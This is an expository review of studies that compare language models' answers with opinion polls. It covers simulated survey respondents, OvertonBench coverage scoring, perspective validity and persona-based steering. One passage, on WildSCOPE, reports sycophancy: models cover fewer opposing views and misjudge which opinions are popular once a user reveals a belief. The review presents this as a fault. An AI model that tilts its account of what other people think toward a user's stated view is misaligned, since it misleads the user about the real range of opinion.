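Giving every option an equal share would score 0.363, where lower is better. GPT-4 scored worse than this when measured by its first-token probabilities, but much better when measured by the percentages it stated. Its first-token probabilities were too concentrated on one or two options. Flattening them improved the score to 0.273, so much of the error came from overconfidence rather than from favoring the wrong answers.

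Meister and colleagues call the difference between the last two columns a knowledge-to-simulation gap, because models describe a group's opinions better than they simulate them. Part of the gap is sampling error, since 30 answers drawn at random from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. A model that writes 30 answers in one reply can also balance later answers against earlier ones, which a model answering one user at a time can't do.

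Sampling separate answers from a model matches polls less closely than asking it to state percentages. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) asked each question five times, either in the same words or in five paraphrases. On OpinionQA's scale, their five main models averaged 64% with either method and 80% with stated percentages. Some of the difference arises because five answers can only give shares in steps of 20 points.

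How researchers read answers from a model may also explain why studies disagree about whether models can stand in for survey respondents. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 Pew questions about the economy. In one test, the models answered in their own words as if in an interview, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's options. In the other test, the models being compared stated percentages. The table gives total variation distances.

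| Model | Interviews, base | Interviews, post-trained | Percentages, base | Percentages, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models gave more realistic individual answers in interviews, but post-trained models were mostly better at stating percentages. Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested only on stating percentages, had a distance of 0.142. The base models' lead in interviews is less impressive given that assigning every option an equal share would score 0.271. However, they clearly beat equal shares on Wasserstein distance, so when they chose the wrong option, it tended to be close to the right one.

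No single one of the three readings is correct, because people use models in different ways. Someone who asks an assistant one question gets one sample of its possible answers, while a researcher planning a survey can ask for percentages. Researchers who claim that a model matches a population therefore have to state how they read its answers.

### How many respondents a model is worth

A distance of 0.142 means little to someone deciding whether to pay for a poll. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, convert a model's error into the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally accurate. If a share $\theta_k$ of the population chooses option $k$, the expected squared error of a random sample of $n$ people is

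$$\frac{V}{n}, \qquad V = \sum_k \theta_k(1-\theta_k)$$

A model with an average squared error of $G$ is then worth $r = V/G$ respondents.

The researchers tested 16 models on 961 questions from seven established survey programs. Thirteen models stated percentages, and for the three smallest the researchers used next-token probabilities. Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a random sample of 23 respondents, GPT-6 Astra as a sample of 21, and the five open models as samples of 6 to 8. On a question that splits 60 to 40, a random sample of 23 people is typically off by about 10 percentage points. Reusing another country's survey result for the same question was as accurate as a sample of 10 respondents, which was better than any of the open models.

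Some of the older results may reflect survey data that the models memorized in training. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses (2026)*, which compared GPT-4o mini with a 2022 American survey, warns that published summaries of the survey may have been in the training data. Bang and colleagues found a likely case of memorization. Claude Fable 5.2's answers were as informative as 345 respondents on 21 questions from the widely cited General Social Survey, but only as informative as 13 to 79 respondents on the other six survey programs.

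They therefore added 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after the models' training. The models were worth 7 to 49 respondents on these. Most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where every model does better, so the higher figures don't show that new questions are easier. On surveys of Africa and Latin America, the best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents.

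The errors are also concentrated in a minority of questions. The worst tenth accounted for half of the best model's squared error, so a model that is accurate on average can still be far off on a given question. Asking several models doesn't help much, because they tend to make similar errors. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. All 16 models combined were as accurate as a poll of 25 respondents.

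Including real poll results in the prompt helps more. On a weekly American poll, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents without poll results, 39 with the results of three other questions, and about 50 with half the survey. The gain was largest for subgroups such as Republicans or young people, where the strongest model was worth 27 members of the group without poll data and 163 with the result for the whole public. It evidently predicts how American groups differ from the public better than it predicts where the public stands.

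### Training models on poll results

Poll results that help in a prompt may also help in training. The simplest method corrects a model's output without changing the model. Kambhatla and colleagues fitted a regression that adjusts the share a model gives an option. For example, if about 60% of people choose an option when the model gives it 90%, the regression might lower 90% to about 60%. Across 15 models and three surveys, the correction raised alignment on unseen questions by 16.3% on average, although it made the match worse for some groups. It worked with only one to ten real distributions.

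Much of this gain may have nothing to do with the information the models contain. For the World Values Survey without demographic prompts, nine of the 15 published combinations of model and method have the same corrected score, 80.3%. The most likely explanation is that the fitted correction discards the model's output and gives every option an equal share.

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Nelson Jo (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to give each option letter a probability matching that option's share of responses in OpinionQA. On questions the model had not seen, the average Wasserstein distance between its answer distribution and the poll's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Training on one topic also improved the match on other topics in all but one case. Some of the largest gains were on trust in institutions after training on politics or COVID-19.

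Flattening the original model's probabilities by one fixed amount already reduced the distance to 0.17, more than half of the improvement. Some of the transfer between topics may therefore come only from the model learning to be less certain. The training also made the model worse at general-knowledge questions. A second version, trained on answers from *Family Feud*, got better at those questions but often told jokes without a punchline and left about a third of its stories unfinished.

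Training a model on survey data can bring its answers closer to people's on average while narrowing their range. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, trained models on 15 World Values Survey questions from 12 countries and tested them on six others. Each prompt described one real respondent in about 60 words, and the model predicted that person's answer. Tulu 3 70B, the most accurate model after training, improved from 49.7% to 57.9% correct. Its answer distributions also moved closer to the real ones, with the Wasserstein distance falling from 0.69 to 0.55. But the standard deviation of its answers fell from 64% of the human figure to 50%. For Nigeria, its answers had only 11% of the human spread, compared with 70% to 87% for Western countries.

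A model can raise its accuracy by narrowing its answers in this way. Always giving the most common answer in each country would score 63.2%, even though the answers would not vary within a country. Similarly, a model that knows only a little about a townsperson would most likely be right if it guessed that he supports library fines, and it would make the same guess about nearly everybody. Adding randomness to the model's choice of answers did not fix the narrowing, because it changed only 3.7% of them.

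Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, reached a more hopeful conclusion with four small models and three surveys, including the World Values Survey. They measured the chance that two independent answers to a question are the same:

$$C(P) = \sum_y P(y)^2$$

In the town that splits 55%, 30% and 15% over library fines, the squares of the shares add up to 0.415. For a model that always says yes, the sum is 1, which is 2.4 times as high. Before training, three of the four models had typical ratios of model sum to human sum between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on enough survey data, all four had ratios close to 1.

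Different training methods probably explain part of the disagreement. Skobelev and colleagues trained their models to predict the answers people gave, which rewards matching how often people chose each answer. Ziaei's Tulu model learned from pairs of answers in which one was marked as better, so its training rewarded favoring one answer over the other. A smaller model in Ziaei's study, which went through both kinds of training, had 73% of the human spread at the start, 68% after learning to predict answers, and 62% after learning from pairs.

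Skobelev and colleagues' measure is also easier to satisfy. A model that gave the town's three answers 15%, 30% and 55% of the time would have a perfect ratio of 1, even though it swaps the shares of the most and least popular answers.

### Flattened and exaggerated differences between countries

A model can also get the spread within each country roughly right but misjudge how much countries differ. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measure this directly. For each question $q$, they average the countries' distributions $p_{c,q}$ to get $\bar p_q$, then calculate how far the countries are from that average:

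$$CD = \frac{1}{|Q||C|}\sum_{q}\sum_{c} JS(p_{c,q}, \bar p_q)$$

Here $|Q|$ and $|C|$ are the numbers of questions and countries. Cultural Divergence Preservation (CDP) is the model's figure as a percentage of the human figure. A CDP below 100% means the model understates the differences between countries, and a CDP above 100% means it exaggerates them.

They tested four open models on questions from the World Values Survey and a personality test. When the prompt gave only the country where the respondent was born and lived, CDP ranged from 184% to 501%. With detailed personas, which gave each simulated respondent a job, beliefs and habits, it ranged from 14% to 59%. These percentages overstate the distortion, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of a difference. A CDP of 400% means that differences between countries are about twice their real size, and 25% means about half.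 Grief-Albert and colleagues found similar factors for American groups in their interviews, where post-trained models roughly doubled the differences between groups and base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

Detailed personas often scored better on the usual distance measures even though they flattened the differences between countries. For Qwen3.5 27B on the World Values Survey, the average divergence from each country's real answers was 0.085 with detailed personas and 0.247 with the country alone. Real differences between the six countries are small compared with the models' errors. An otherwise perfect simulation that gave every country the same average distribution would have only 9.3% of the typical model's error. A developer who chose a method by distance alone could therefore erase most of the differences between countries without noticing.

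The flattening may come more from the personas than from the models, because the researchers drew the personas' traits from the same list for every country. A simulated Kenyan was as likely as a simulated German to have a given job or belief.

A model can have a CDP near 100% and still match the real answers poorly. Gemma 3 4B reached 99% with one method, but its divergence from the real answers was 0.331, nearly four times Qwen's best figure. CDP also doesn't account for the direction of a difference, as Chae and colleagues acknowledge. If 80% of people in one country and 20% in another chose an option, and a model reversed those figures, its CDP would still be 100%.

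### Errors in the polls

The poll results in these comparisons are also estimates. With 1,000 respondents and a 60–40 split, the typical sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points, which hardly matters when models are off by 10 points. But if a group has only 40 respondents, a model that exactly matched the group's true opinion would still show a total variation distance of about 0.06 on average, so models look worse on small groups than they are. Bang and colleagues subtract this expected error for the weekly polls, where they know the sample sizes.

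Larger samples don't fix problems with the questions. If the town's pollsters had asked about fining "people who keep books that others are waiting for", more than 55% would probably have said yes. Santurkar and colleagues note that answers depend on how specific a question is and that some respondents give the answer they think sounds good. Across countries, translation and how interviewers reach people can create differences unrelated to opinion. Opinions also change over time, and the Pew survey in *Emulate or Estimate?* dates from 2019, while the models were trained on text up to 2024 or 2025.

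Multiple-choice questions also differ from most conversations with an assistant. Durmus and colleagues point out that survey designers wrote their questions for people, which limits the test's construct validity when a model takes it. A model that puts 99% probability on one option might still describe several views when a user asks about the subject in ordinary language.

### Whether an assistant should match public opinion

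Even a perfect match between a model's answers and public opinion might be undesirable. Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA "a probe rather than a benchmark" because a model that copied the public's opinions would also copy its prejudices. No single set of default answers could match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. A model that matches a population by sampling its answers at random serves individual users badly. A resident who asked it twice whether the library should charge fines might get a yes one day and a no the next, for no reason.

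This objection applies to the opinions a model gives as its own, but it is much weaker when someone asks what other people think. If a librarian wants to know how the town feels about fines, 55%, 30% and 15% is the right answer, and 90% is wrong. Wu and Bodhwani likewise separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs, which may mean giving a neglected view more room than its share of the population.

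Poll comparisons also help find views that a model neglects. A developer may have good reasons not to match the American public's answers, but would still want to know that a model gives a 1% probability to an answer that 41% of Americans chose.

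## Studies of whether an answer represents people's views

People usually ask an assistant about a contested subject in their own words and get back a few paragraphs, which can mention several views. Researchers can therefore test whether a response includes all the reasonable views, a property called Overton pluralism. They usually measure coverage, the share of people's views on a question that the response represents. To calculate it, they need a list of the views and a rule for deciding whether the response represents each one.

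Sorensen and colleagues suggested that datasets of human values could supply the list of views. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that two earlier tests used one such dataset, ValuePrism, to check whether a response implied its values. GPT-4 wrote those values, so the tests could not show whether people would recognize their own views in a response. Poole-Dayan and colleagues instead collected views from people for their test, OvertonBench.

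### How OvertonBench works

The study recruited 1,208 people in the United States, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of 60 questions, so each question had about 60 participants. Fifteen questions were political, on subjects such as gun control and tariffs. The other 45 concerned values and everyday life, for example whether children should look after their parents in old age. For each question, participants did the following:

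1. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read responses from eight models and rated each from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully) on "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?"
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements, most of them by other participants.

The researchers then grouped participants who voted similarly and treated each group as one viewpoint. They adapted the method from Polis, an online tool for mapping opinion in large discussions. The method doesn't fix the number of groups in advance, and it can put a person whose votes are unusual into a new group. The researchers found an average of 9.6 viewpoints per political question and 7.1 for the others.

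People approved 85% of the statements by others in their own group and 49% of those by people outside it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the groups are real. However, part of the gap arises because the groups were defined using the same votes.

If $W(x)$ is the set of viewpoints on question $x$, the coverage of model $M$'s response is

$$\text{Coverage}(M,x) = \frac{1}{|W(x)|}\sum_{y \in W(x)} \mathbf{1}\{y \in M(x)\}$$

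The term in the sum is 1 if the response covers viewpoint $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. A response covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it give the response a mean rating of at least 4. The paper's formal definition instead requires a majority of them to feel represented. A response rated 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2 would meet the formal definition but not the threshold of 4, because its mean rating is 3.8. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions.

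The gun control question had six viewpoints. A response that covers two of them, one calling for stricter laws and one accepting some regulation while affirming gun rights, has a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. Another version of the score weights each viewpoint by its share of participants. About 61% of participants held the first view and 5% the second, so the response scores about 0.66 on this version.

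OpenAI's o4-mini received those scores on this question. The other seven models scored zero, so none of them covered even the view held by 61%. Some of their responses may well have mentioned stricter laws, but someone who wants such laws might give only a 3 to a balanced answer that spends half its length on the case against them.

The two versions of the score can differ widely. On climate policy, five models each covered one of four viewpoints and scored 0.25. o4-mini covered the view held by 80% of participants, while the other four models covered a view held by 5%.

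### What the models scored

The scores below are adjusted for how hard the questions were. Across all 60 questions, they range from 0.35 to 0.42, although the upper figure is 0.41 in the paper's summary.

| Model | All 60 questions | All 60, weighted | 15 political | 45 on values and everyday life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
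| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

On the unweighted score for all 60 questions, only Gemma differed reliably from the average. The models' ranking also depends heavily on the questions. DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the others, while o4-mini came first on the political questions and second to last on the others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues reported o4-mini as the best model in an earlier version of the study, which had 100 people and 30 questions.

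Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.169, and every model scored higher. Most models would have represented more participants by satisfying only the largest group every time, which would give a weighted score of 0.524. Only DeepSeek V3 scored higher than that. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more within large groups, which makes it harder to reach a mean of 4.

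They also counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight responses covered it. This pooled score was 0.687 (0.768 when weighted), so the eight responses together still left almost a third of the viewpoints uncovered. Some of the gain from pooling must be due to chance, because a person who rates eight responses even slightly carelessly will probably give one of them a 4.

Luck matters here because many of the viewpoints belong to a single person. Some group sizes can be calculated from the published scores for each question. On gay conversion, two of the 13 viewpoints accounted for 50 of the 61 participants, and the other 11 had one person each. On firing government workers, at least 12 of the 19 viewpoints had only one holder. A model can lose much of its score on such questions by failing to satisfy a dozen people, some of whom may be in their own group only because they voted on few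 statements. The weighted score is more informative on these questions because a lone participant counts for less than 2% of it.

Changing the threshold had a moderate effect on the ranking. With cut-offs between 3.6 and 3.9, the top three models stayed the same, but the typical Kendall correlation with the original ranking was 0.64, meaning about 82% of model pairs kept their order. The models' scores are so close that small changes can easily reorder them.

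### Neutral answers and represented views

Developers often aim for political neutrality, which differs from coverage. A response can seem neutral because it gives no view or a bland middle position that few people hold. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their political scores with the results of an earlier study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, in which people judged which of two responses leaned further toward one party. The two studies shared seven models and 15 questions.

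Models that people judged more neutral tended to have lower coverage, with a correlation of −0.41, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues see as a potential trade-off between neutrality and pluralism. But with only seven models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 in either direction to be statistically significant, so this one could easily be due to chance.

If the trade-off is real, the rating question may help cause it. An answer that takes a side can get high ratings from everyone on that side, while one that presents both sides may get a 3 from each group and cover neither group. The model with the highest political coverage, o4-mini, was also the second most slanted in the earlier study. On a question about carbon emissions, it covered only the majority's view, which favored regulation.

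### Predicting the ratings with a model

Paying 1,208 people to rate every new model would be slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings. For each prediction, Gemini saw what the participant had written and how that participant had rated the other seven responses to the same question. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging the participant's seven other ratings.

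The main result is a rank correlation of 0.88 between the predicted and human scores on the political questions. That figure overstates how well the judge ranks models. The researchers replaced the human ratings with predicted ones for one model at a time before ranking all eight again, so seven models kept their human ratings in each comparison, which made a high correlation likely. The rank correlation between the paper's eight predicted scores and its eight human scores is only about 0.26. Most of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Gemini ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68.

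The prediction for Claude was 0.10 too high, and the gap between the best and worst models on these questions was only 0.14. The judge may be good enough to discard the weakest of many training variants. Poole-Dayan and colleagues propose this as one use and recommend a human study for the finalists.

The judge also scored three models released in the second half of 2025. Grok 4 received 0.348, GPT-5.1 received 0.327, and Gemini 3 Pro came last of all 11 models with 0.188. The judge's errors are too large to distinguish between the first two. All the models that people rated came out before mid-2025, so OvertonBench has no human scores for the systems in use in late 2026.

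### Including a view or satisfying its holders

In the later paper *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to list many perspectives in one answer. They kept OvertonBench's questions and participants but changed what the judge had to decide. They observed that the original judge prompt often favors responses that take one stance, because it asks whether a single user would feel that the whole response represents their view.

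Fu and colleagues instruct the judge not to lower a response's score merely because it includes several perspectives. A response gets a 4 if it contains a clear and sufficiently prominent perspective that matches the user's view. They call this an adjusted setting and acknowledge that it measures "perspective inclusion" rather than the user's sense of being represented.

Suppose a response about library fines gives one fair paragraph each to fining everyone, fining nobody and fining only adults. A resident who opposes all fines may feel that two-thirds of the response argues against her and give it a 3. If residents with the other two views react the same way, the response covers none of the three views under the original rule. Under the changed prompt, the same response can cover all three because each view has a clear paragraph.

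Inclusion is closer to the definition of Overton pluralism, but felt representation can reveal problems that inclusion misses, such as a paragraph against fines that states the position so weakly that its supporters wouldn't recognize it. It would be better to ask people directly whether the response states their view fairly, whatever else it contains. OvertonBench's participants didn't answer that question, so nobody has checked the changed judge against human ratings of inclusion. Fu and colleagues also used a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so their scores aren't comparable with the 0.35 to 0.42 in the table.

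They trained the models with a reward made up of three parts:

- **Coverage**, worth up to 1.5 points, is the share of reference perspectives on a situation that the response matches. A small language model decides which sentences match, and each sentence can match only one reference.
- **Uniqueness**, worth up to 0.3, is the share of the listed perspectives that aren't near-duplicates of each other.
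- **Format**, worth up to 0.2, depends on the response having a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary.

The uniqueness reward was necessary because, without it, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote longer and longer answers, which gave it more chances to match a reference. Despite the extra text, coverage was about the same as with the reward.

Fu and colleagues took the references from ValuePrism, removed duplicates, and had another model add perspectives where too few remained. On new situations from this dataset, training raised Qwen3 8B's score on an automatic measure of how well responses expressed the references from 21.0 to 47.2. GPT-5.4, which they told to give several perspectives, scored 39.2. On OvertonBench, which uses views that people wrote, GPT-5.4 scored higher, with 0.441 compared with 0.428 for the trained Qwen3 8B. Part of Qwen3 8B's lead on the first test probably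 came from learning what kinds of perspective ValuePrism contains.

Training still helped on the human views, since Qwen3 8B scored only 0.337 before training when told to give several perspectives. That instruction may have lowered its score, because it specified historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints, which are angles of analysis and not positions that people take. A prompt for the main opinions people hold might have closed some of the gap without any training.

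### Views taken from online discussions

Researchers can collect people's views from online discussions without running a new survey. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) built a dataset, WildSCOPE, from about 1,200 threads in three Reddit communities, one each on economics, politics and whether the person posting was in the wrong in a quarrel. Their evaluation method, PLURALEVAL, breaks the comments into single claims, groups claims that express the same opinion and summarizes each group. A language model then checks which of these opinions a response contains.

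The model under test gives several different opinions in response to one request, such as ten that people might have about a situation. This is easier than the task in OvertonBench, where the models answered ordinary questions without being told to list several views.

Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief, because the models listed fewer opposing opinions. Mundada and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The change is plainly a fault in this setting. If a resident says she finds library fines cruel and then asks what other people think, her opinion has no bearing on the correct answer.

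GPT-4.1 was also worse at judging which opinions are popular when the user stated a belief. It had to say which of two opinions in the threads about quarrels had received more votes from Reddit users. In an extra check that Mundada and colleagues ran for the paper's reviewers, its accuracy fell from 77.4% without a stated belief to 71.2% with one.

To test how reliable the matching was, Mundada and colleagues had two people check 100 of the language model's decisions. The checkers agreed with 80%. In most of the other cases, the language model had accepted an opinion that was on the same topic but subtly different. Mundada and colleagues argue that this leniency affects all models alike, so comparisons between them still hold. But it makes the absolute coverage figures too high. It could also hide part of the effect of a stated belief, for instance if a response mentions an opposing argument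 only to dismiss it and is still counted as covering that argument.

The same reviewer wanted evidence that people perceive high-scoring responses as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that raters would first have to know all the views in the crowd. That is true when one rater judges a whole response, but OvertonBench avoids this problem because each person answers only about their own view.

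To match or count views, a model must recognize the same opinion in different words. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested this skill directly in *PERSPECTRA*. They took 762 opinions for and against 100 claims from Kialo, a debate website, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one five times in the style of related Reddit comments. The tested models had to count the different opinions in a passage, match a rewritten argument to its original and identify which side a mixture of arguments favored.

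Models tended to count too many opinions. A model that did this when judging answers would count two phrasings of one view as separate opinions and give a repetitive answer too much credit. But the rewriting may have added some of the extra opinions. In one published example, the original opinion is that DC comics have better characters than Marvel comics. The rewritten version begins with a concession that Marvel may be better at team stories, which a careful reader could count as another opinion. The human annotators still gave that version full marks for fidelity.

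Coverage also depends on whether researchers look at one response or many. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) compared sets of book reviews written by models with human reviews from Goodreads. They grouped sentences from 1,000 human reviews of each book by meaning, then checked how many of these groups appeared in the models' reviews and how often. Some models covered nearly the full range of points but underrepresented the rarer ones. Someone reading a single review would therefore probably miss those points, even though the whole set has high coverage.

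### Which views have to be covered

OvertonBench takes its definition of a reasonable view from Sorensen and colleagues. But in practice every group counts, even a group of one, so a view needs neither evidence nor many supporters. The researchers chose contested questions and dropped political ones on which nearly everyone agreed, but they did not screen the answers.

One of the 60 questions asks for a conspiracy theory that is likely to be true. To get a perfect score, a response would have to satisfy every group of participants, including people who believe a theory with no evidence behind it. The weighted score reduces the penalty for leaving out such a view, but it would do the same for a well-supported view that few people hold.

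Other studies leave the decision about which views to include to different people. In ValuePrism, GPT-4 proposed the considerations and crowd workers approved them. In WildSCOPE, the list of views depends on who uses Reddit, and a reviewer pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. The questions on values in OvertonBench came from people around the world, but only Americans supplied the views. An answer about whether women should mostly be homemakers could therefore cover every American viewpoint and still omit one that is common elsewhere.

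People disagree even about which claims are fact and which are opinion. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu collected 1,139 claims that Wikidata, a public database of facts, records as disputed. For example, two governments may each claim the same island. None of the four models tested reliably acknowledged the disputes, and letting the models reason first did more harm than good. A test limited to questions of opinion would miss a response that names one owner for the island, because the response looks like a statement of fact.

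*POW* (2025) uses the term "Overton window" differently, mapping the most extreme political positions that 28 models will express. A model with a wide window in this sense might argue for any position when pressed but mention only one when answering an ordinary question.

Coverage scores don't show who should decide which views count. But test designers can state the rule they used, for example that a view counts if at least 5% of a named population holds it and it doesn't contradict established facts. A developer who disagrees with the 5% threshold can then recalculate the score with another figure.

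### Whether anyone holds the listed views

Scoring a model only on coverage rewards it for listing as many views as possible, since an extra view can raise the score but never directly lowers it. A response may therefore include positions that hardly anyone holds, which misleads the reader about the debate. Wu and Bodhwani say researchers should also show that people in the reference population hold the listed views or find them defensible. They call this evidence perspective validity.

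If $V$ is the set of views that a response lists and $W$ is the set that people hold, the two measures are

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|V \cap W|}{|W|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|V \cap W|}{|V|}$$

Suppose a response lists the town's three views on library fines and adds three that nobody there holds, such as jailing people who return books late. Its coverage is 1, but its validity is 0.5. A response that lists only two of the three real views has a coverage of 0.67 and a validity of 1. Many readers would be better off with the second response because every view it lists is real.

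The training reward of Fu and colleagues has the same gap. If a situation has ten reference perspectives and a well-formatted response lists eight distinct perspectives, five of which match the references, the response earns 0.9 for coverage, 0.3 for uniqueness and 0.2 for format, or 1.4 in total. If the other three are invented, removing them would leave the reward at 1.4, so training does not discourage the model from including them.

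PLURALEVAL measures validity, which it calls precision, as the share of the model's opinions that appear in the Reddit thread. But a thread contains only what its commenters wrote, so a real view that nobody posted counts as an error.

Small samples cause the same problem in surveys. If 1% of the population holds a view, a random sample of 60 people, about the number who answered each OvertonBench question, has about a 55% chance of including nobody who holds it ($0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$). For a view held by 5%, the chance is about 5%. Researchers can reduce the problem by showing participants each view from the response and asking whether they hold it or consider it defensible. People can recognize a view as defensible even if they would never have written it down, so a modest sample could identify a rare view as defensible when none of its members holds it.

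## Experiments that steer a model to a stated view or group

Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to represent a given view or group faithfully when asked. For example, someone preparing for a town debate on library fines may want a good case against fines, or a forecast of what the town's retired people will say, rather than a list of every view. A few extra words in the prompt are usually enough to change a model's answer, but to show that the new answer is what retired people would say, researchers need data from retired people.

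### Distance before and after steering

Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring the distance between the model's answers and the group's real answers twice, without steering and with it:

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_g, P_H^g)$$

Here $P_H^g$ is how group $g$ answers, $P_0$ is how the model answers by default, and $P_g$ is how it answers when told to speak for the group. $D$ is a distance such as total variation. A positive $\Delta_g$ means steering brought the model's answers closer to the group's.

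Suppose a survey of retired townspeople gives the figures in the top row, and a researcher tries two steering prompts.

| | Fine everyone | No fines | Fine only adults | Distance from retired people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired people | 70% | 20% | 10% | |
| Model by default | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Model with prompt A | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Model with prompt B | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0.25 |

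Both prompts move the model toward fining everyone, which is the right direction. For prompt A, $\Delta_g$ is 0.20 − 0.05 = +0.15. Prompt B changes the answers much more but overshoots, so $\Delta_g$ is 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, meaning the model's answers are further from those of retired people than they were without the prompt.

The GlobalOpinionQA study had a similar case. When the model answered as a Russian, it overshot so far on a question about sex between unmarried adults that its error grew from about 30 points to 43.

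A positive $\Delta_g$ can also be misleading. If a model's distance from the group falls from 0.60 to 0.50, its answers are still far from the group's, so researchers should report both distances. A prompt may just make an overconfident model less certain, which would bring its answers closer to those of almost any group. Researchers can check for this by comparing the steered answers with those of a different group, such as students.

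Wu and Bodhwani also recommend checking that the improvement persists when the prompt is reworded, that steering doesn't affect unrelated abilities, and that answers stay nearly the same on questions where groups agree. For example, if 80% of both retired people and students want the library open on Saturdays, the model's estimate should be about 80% whichever group the prompt names. A test with only divisive questions can't show whether a model produces false differences between groups that agree.

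### Group labels and stereotypes

The simplest way to steer a model is to describe a person's demographic traits to it. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested what this adds in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*. Two small open models answered 31 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey for each of about 2,350 respondents. They answered once with a description of up to eight of the respondent's traits, such as age, religion and job, and once without it.

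The description made no significant difference overall. Llama 2 13B gave the respondent's real answer 37.0% of the time without it and 36.6% with it, while Qwen3 4B improved from 39.1% to 39.8%. Random guessing would score 27.3%. The description hardly changed the results on most questions but changed them considerably on a few.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same traits as the simulated user. On American social attitudes, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tied with it. On values in 63 countries, the table scored 38.8% and the best model 27.7%.

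The models did respond to the traits, but too strongly. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the variation in answers a trait explains:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{total variation}}$$

This share is 0 if every group has the same average answer and 1 if a person's group completely determines the answer. Among real Americans, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles and 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. In the models' answers, political views explained 60% to 69% of the variation on gender roles and up to about 67% on confidence in banks. The share can rise because the groups' averages move apart or because people within a group answer more alike, and both are forms of stereotyping. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest.

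Chen and colleagues also tested whether models invent splits between groups that largely agree. They counted a split as invented if the real groups differed by at most 10 percentage points but the model's groups differed by at least 25. On the international survey, this happened in up to 41% of cases.

Chance may explain some of these splits. The human figures come from the full surveys, but the models' figures come from only about 100 simulated people per question. If 100 people fall into seven groups and their answers are unrelated to the groups, $\eta^2$ will average about 6% (6/99). Chance could therefore account for much of the typical excess on the American questions, which was 3 to 10 percentage points, but not for a figure of 67%.

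A longer description doesn't necessarily fix the problem, since the detailed personas that Chae and colleagues tested flattened the differences between countries instead.

### Past judgments and value profiles

A person's past judgments are more direct evidence of their views than demographic traits are. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared both with value profiles, which are short descriptions of someone's values in ordinary language, such as "High tolerance for offensive language". One language model writes the profile from some of a person's ratings, and a second model uses it to predict the person's other ratings.

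They trained a separate copy of the second model, Gemma 2 9B, for each kind of information, then tested it on people who weren't in the training data. They measured how much the information improved the predictions:

$$I = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, R)$$

$H$ is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the person's actual rating $Y$ of item $X$, and $R$ is the information the model is given about the person. Suppose $p$ is 50% with no information about the person, 57% with a profile and 60% with past ratings. With natural logarithms, $H$ is 0.69, 0.56 and 0.51. The profile lowers $H$ by 0.13 and the ratings lower it by 0.18, so the profile keeps about 72% of the useful information in the ratings.

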